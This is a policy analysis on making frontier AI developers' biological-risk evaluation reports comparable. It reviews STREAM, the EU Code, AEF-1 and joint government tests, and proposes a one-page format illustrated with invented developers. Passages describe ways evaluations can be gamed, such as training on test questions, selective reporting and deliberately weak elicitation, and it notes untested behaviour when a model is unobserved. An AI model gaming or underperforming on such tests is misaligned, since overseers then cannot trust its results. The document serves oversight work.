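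In return, METR could publish the joint report without the companies' approval. Some companies had a right of approval in earlier arrangements, but this time they saw a draft only a week before publication. METR stands by its conclusions but says the process was not designed to provide robust accountability. Its later study of Anthropic examined that company's records in more depth, but it isn't a comparison either, because it covers only one developer.

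An assessor with a legal right to the same evidence would not need to let companies withdraw without public notice or to avoid comparing them. Without such a right, METR could name the companies it invites before the work begins, so readers would notice if one dropped out. Some companies might then refuse to take part, but the public would know which ones.

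## How a common reporting format could work

In spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tested new models on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind reported how uncertain its score was but not how well human experts do, and the other two companies did the opposite. As Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), readers couldn't compare the three results properly, although each company could have supplied the missing details in a few lines.

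A common reporting format would make every developer supply such details, but it is hard to design. Companies have to fill it in the same way so that readers can compare the entries. It also has to outlast any particular test, because models eventually become too capable for a test or learn its answers. And it has to be safe to publish, so it can't require a full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen. Members of an international network of government institutes, which includes the UK AI Security Institute, have left open how flexible a report template should be and what evaluators should withhold.

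### Form, test and pass mark

Developers could agree on the form of their reports, on the test, or on the pass mark.

If companies share only a reporting format, each answers the same questions about whatever test it ran. A reader can then see, for example, that one company switched off its model's safeguards and spent three weeks trying to draw out the model's full abilities, while another left the safeguards on and stopped after a day. The reader still can't tell which model is more dangerous. Comparing the models' abilities requires running the same test on both and scoring the results by the same rules.

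A common pass mark would let a reader say that one model is acceptable and another isn't. It is the hardest of the three to agree on, because it depends on how much risk the public should bear. A pass mark also means little without a common test. If two companies promise that their models will score below 50% on tests the companies chose themselves, the one whose test has harder questions can keep its promise more easily.

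It makes sense to start with the form, which requires the least agreement.

### What STREAM requires and what companies reported

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already provides a detailed reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Version 1 has 28 criteria and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and scored, how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the developer's overall interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and one point for meeting the fuller version. For example, to earn the half point on one criterion, a developer must state how many questions the model answered and,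 if it used only part of a longer test, explain how it chose them.

The most useful criterion is probably the one on ruling out a danger. For full credit, the developer must state which scores would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues use the invented example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scored lower would almost certainly lack expert-level laboratory skill, because the questions are much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for further tests. A developer that commits to this in advance can't decide what a score means after seeing it.

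STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to notice the flaws. They warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed and colleagues applied version 1 to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet them all. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google DeepMind's it was 5 of 19.

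The companies could improve their reports a lot by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. The lack of a full account of elicitation is the most serious of these gaps, because the results depend so much on elicitation.

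All three reports came out before STREAM did, so these results are a baseline and don't show whether companies have adopted the standard. The three assessors had helped write the standard, though they sent each company their judgements for comment. The assessors chose reports with more detail than most, so other developers would probably have done worse.

A common format needs to record how each test was run, as well as its name and the score. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick a single right answer. o3's improvement showed up only in a harder version run later by SecureBio, which created the test. That version required the models to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%.

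Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and found it somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors Gemini. The same scores fit both "somewhat better than the last Gemini" and the much more alarming "roughly as good as an expert".

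### Reporting the argument, the outsider and the settings

STREAM version 1 covers benchmarks, which provide only part of the evidence for a safety claim. Other documents cover the argument built on that evidence and who checked it.

The EU Code's Model Report covers a company's whole case for one model. The Code gives companies common headings for the report but doesn't set a common pass mark. A company that signs the safety chapter must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold. Its evaluations must also be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A faulty answer key would undermine the first kind of validity, and a laboratory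 task unlike real laboratory work would undermine the second.

A safety-case template divides a safety argument into steps. To show that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, a developer would list the ways an attacker might use it and choose tasks that represent the hardest parts. It would then show that the model fails those tasks and argue that the testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed. Each step needs its own evidence, so a reader can see where the argument is weak. However, two companies may argue for the same conclusion in quite different ways, so a template is more useful for checking one company's claim than for comparing claims between companies.

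AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers outside evaluators' working conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1, updated on 4 December 2025. Two of the standard's authors came from SecureBio. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 requires that evaluators can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. Evaluators benefit from a standard that makes developers provide these conditions.

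Adan and colleagues compared eight evaluations involving African researchers with AEF-1 and found that none documented all the minimum conditions for those researchers. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A reporting format could still use the conditions as a checklist and require every claim of independent evaluation to list any conditions the evaluator lacked.

Guidance on running the tests is less settled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on draft guidance about benchmarks. The international network's guidance, published that July, still linked to the draft. NIST has also published a statistical method for stating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and demonstrated it on 22 models.

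The network distinguishes between scoring, where testers should always apply the same rules to every model, and prompting, where they don't always have to use the same prompts. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another makes the comparison less fair, so testers should look for the best prompts for each model and record how much effort this took. They should also record how many attempts a model gets at each question, since one tester could honestly report 30% with one attempt and another could report 83% for the same model with five.

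The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people. It only partly covers agents, so a developer could follow it fully and still have little evidence for many of the most important claims.

### What went wrong when governments shared a test

The network's institutes ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise by the whole network. The joint exercises show how hard it is to establish even one common test.

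The February exercise covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes annotation guidelines and separate analyses of languages from Cantonese to Telugu. Singapore's institute ran every language test on its own platform and wrote the guide for the people who marked the answers. Using one platform removed differences in software, but markers still had to decide what counted as a safe answer. In Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions, which one marker might call a refusal and another a failure.

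In July the institutes tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how two models acted as agents in nine languages, two others judged them, and people then checked the judgements. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network had no Indian member to help with the first two. A model could therefore look safer or more dangerous in Hindi than in English simply because the judge misread its answers.

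The people checking the judges could see the judges' verdicts. This may have made them more likely to agree, so the figures could overstate how reliable the judges are. It would have been better for people to mark at least some of the answers before seeing the verdicts.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* notes that human and automated scores may differ because people hold different opinions about a task and its context. For example, an agent that passes on a colleague's phone number might be leaking private data in one office but doing its job in another. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a smaller test that Korea and Singapore ran later, with more realistic tasks in settings such as customer service.

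The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July test, but a lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. The records don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Such control would matter a great deal in a common test of frontier developers, because whoever writes the scoring rules decides what counts as harm.

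The institutes said that the July results mattered less to them than the lessons about method, so nobody should use the scores to rank models. The exercise was worthwhile as a trial of methods, and it suggests that a common format should record how well an automated judge agreed with people in each language.

### A one-page format

The format in the table combines elements of these documents, and no institution has adopted it. The example entries are for two invented developers, Cedar and Elm, which both claim that their models fall below a threshold for biological risk.

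| Entry | What to state | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The ability, the user and the harm | The model gives people with basic biology training no significant help in making a known biological weapon | The same |
| System version | The version tested and any change before release | The released version | A version from seven weeks before release; training continued |
| Threshold and baseline | The score that would count against the claim, the reason for it, and when the developer chose it | 50%, the average for biology students using the internet; chosen before the test | 50%, the score of the best AI model of 2023; chosen after the test |
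| Test and elicitation effort | Questions, scoring, attempts, tools and time | 200 unpublished questions, one attempt at each; three weeks spent improving prompts on other questions | The same 200 questions, scoring and number of attempts; a standard prompt and one day's work |
| Results with uncertainty | Score and 95% interval | 76 right, or 38% (31% to 45%) | 60 right, or 30% (24% to 36%) |
| Safeguards on or off | Which ones, and how many answers they blocked | Off | On; filters blocked 50 answers, which Elm scored as wrong |
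| Who checked, and with what access | Who paid, what they saw, what they repeated | A non-profit, with money from a common fund, repeated 60 random questions and read the test records | A consultant, with a fee from Elm, read the draft report |
| Redactions | What is missing, why, and who has read it | Questions and two prompting methods; the non-profit read both and says they don't weaken the claim | Questions and the list of topics; no outsider read them |
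| Conditions that void the result | Changes or dates after which the claim lapses | Any further training, any new tool, or six months | "A major new version" |

Most of these entries follow STREAM. The last has no equivalent there and comes from the Code and from Brundage and colleagues' advice that audit findings should lapse when conditions change. The entry on checking draws on AEF-1 and could also include an AI Assurance Level. As Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an evaluator should also explain why it built the test and where the results apply.

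### Comparing Cedar and Elm

A newspaper might report that Elm's model is safer, because 30% is lower than 38%. The entries don't allow that conclusion.

Elm's filters blocked 50 answers. Without the filters, the model's score could have been anywhere from 30%, if it got all 50 wrong, to 55% (110 out of 200), if it got them all right. The top of that range is above Elm's own threshold, so Elm has not shown that its model lacks the ability. It has some evidence that its filters block dangerous questions, but that would support a different claim.

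The gap would be hard to interpret even if Elm had switched the filters off. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points, so the models could be equally capable. An analyst with each model's answers could probably narrow the interval, since both models were given the same questions. But Cedar spent three weeks on its prompts and Elm spent one day, so Cedar's higher score might come from the extra effort.

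The two thresholds don't mean the same thing either. A score of 49% would suggest that Cedar's model was still slightly worse than a student with a search engine. For Elm, it would mean only that the model was no better than one that attackers had been able to use for years. If the 2023 model was already dangerous, Elm's could be dangerous too and still pass. Elm also chose its threshold after it knew its model's score.

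Readers can fairly conclude that Cedar has better evidence for its claim. It tested the version it released, set the threshold in advance and let an outsider repeat part of the work. That doesn't mean Cedar's product is safer to release, because Cedar tested its model only with the safeguards off. The page doesn't show whether the released product has good filters, or any at all, so a malicious customer might get more help from Cedar's model than from Elm's. Neither page shows anything about chemical weapons, cyberattacks or how either model behaves when nobody is watching.

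The entries also show which tests to run next. Elm could test its released version without filters, spending as long on the prompts as Cedar did, and Cedar could repeat its test with the safeguards on. Readers could then compare the models' abilities separately from the protection each company provides.

### Public reports and confidential annexes

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers omit hazardous details from the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues were willing to accept such a statement in place of the details when they scored the 2025 reports.

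A confidential annex could have the same nine entries as the public page, so readers would know where each missing detail belonged. Developers often need to remove less than they might think. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the developer blanks out the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see what kind of task the model was given and how difficult it was compared with the other tasks.

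The outside body should state whether the missing details would change a reasonable reader's conclusion, because merely confirming that it had received the annex would be nearly worthless. The developer should also label each redaction as a security risk or a commercial secret. These labels would have helped readers of METR's redacted November study of Anthropic. A company could still mislabel a commercial secret as a security risk, but the outside body could say so.

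A developer could also publish a short code computed from the annex file, known as a digital fingerprint. The code would no longer match if anyone altered the file, so investigators could confirm after an accident that they were reading the same document the outside body had read. Publishing the code would cost almost nothing and wouldn't reveal what the annex contained.

### Held-back questions and other ways to game the format

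Developers can train their models on test questions they have seen. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that avoids this problem by testing volunteers' models on data their developers haven't seen. It applies common metrics and scoring, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). NIST announced that the first three tasks concern image analysis, so nobody can yet use the programme to compare safety claims, but the same arrangement could suit a test of biology.

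A test with secret questions would be harder to run with frontier models. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the questions have to pass through those servers, and the developer could save them. The tester could insist on hosting the model itself, but developers would worry about theft of the weights. Otherwise, the tester should assume that each question can be used in only one round of testing, which is expensive when specialists have to write the questions.

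Testers also need to set aside some questions while they develop their prompts. Otherwise they may settle on prompts that happen to suit the questions used for scoring. The network suggests using a handful of questions to explore, roughly 70% to 80% to improve the prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. Reed and colleagues describe a private Anthropic test with 33 questions on biological weapons. This split would leave seven to ten of them for the final score, too few to be of much use. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions usually matters more, so testers with a small set should tune their prompts on questions from elsewhere.

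A developer can also game the format without seeing any questions in advance, by running several tests and reporting only the most reassuring result. If Cedar ran five equally difficult tests of 200 questions each and published only the lowest score, that score would on average be about four points too low. To prevent this, a developer could give an outside body a list of its planned tests before starting, then report the results of all of them. The network considers such registration best practice.

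Deliberately weak effort is harder to stop. Elm discloses in its report that it spent only one day on the test. Readers who know the subject will discount the result, but many others won't. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage empty answers by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking in general how the developer made the test. This makes it harder to conceal poor work with a vague description, but a developer could still lie, so an outsider still needs to repeat part of the test.

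### Keeping the format current

The nine entries should change rarely, but the tests will need replacing when models approach the top score or the questions leak. For one round, several models should take both the old test and the new one. Otherwise readers may mistake a change of test for a change in the models. For example, o3's virology score went from 59% to 44% when the scoring changed, and a reader who didn't know about the change would think the model had become much worse.

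The network recommends numbering each version of a test so that people can tell a redesign from an added question or a corrected mistake. Every score should include the version number. The confidential annex should also include the results for each question. An evaluator could then recalculate the score without running the test again if someone later discovers that 20 of Cedar's 200 questions had wrong answers in the answer key.

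Expiry dates are useful only if somebody enforces them. Cedar's result lapses after any further training, but customers cannot tell when that happens. A public register could mark each claim as current or expired, and the developer would have to report the relevant changes. The register should exclude vague conditions such as Elm's "a major new version", because Elm decides what counts as major.

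No existing body is an obvious choice to maintain the form and its tests. Developers know their systems best but would be tempted to keep the easy tests. Evaluators might add requirements that bring them more work. The network's institutes don't sell models or audits, and the UK AI Security Institute expects agreed practices to make evaluations more comparable. But the network didn't publish its first guidance until July 2026, and that guidance covers only part of the field. The network could reasonably maintain the form, with advice from developers and evaluators, while specialists in each risk maintain the tests. Governments would have to set any common pass mark.

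The format also needs to stay short. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, and they tried not to ask for much more work than a rigorous test already requires. If every new concern adds an entry, companies will fill in the form carelessly and readers will stop reading it.

### One score or a profile

STREAM's points are easy to add up, and people will want to publish the total, but it could mislead customers. Suppose each of the nine entries earns one point if it is clear and half a point if it is vague. Cedar would get 9. Elm, whose only vague entry is its expiry condition, would get 8.5, or 94%, even though its evidence doesn't support its claim. Elm scores well because it openly reported the facts that undermine its conclusion. It deserves credit for that, but a customer who saw 94% would probably misunderstand what the credit was for.

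Weighting the entries differently wouldn't solve the problem, because the right weight for an entry can depend on the claim. Testing a model with its safeguards on can undermine a claim about what the model is able to do, but the safeguards have to be on to support a claim about how well they work. Averaging across risks would be even worse, because excellent evidence about cyberattacks doesn't make up for having none about biology.

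A profile keeps the entries separate. A hospital could look at the system version and the safeguards, while a regulator might care more about the threshold and who checked it. But a company that reports on six risks for each of four models would produce 24 pages each round, and few customers would read them.

A short verdict on each claim would be a reasonable compromise. An outside reviewer would mark the claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted, and cite the entry behind the verdict. Reviewers might sometimes disagree, and the verdicts still wouldn't rank the companies. For Cedar, the reviewer might write "supported for the released version, on this test only". For Elm, the verdict would be "unsupported because filters were on during the test". A busy customer could understand that, and Elm could fix the problem by testing again.
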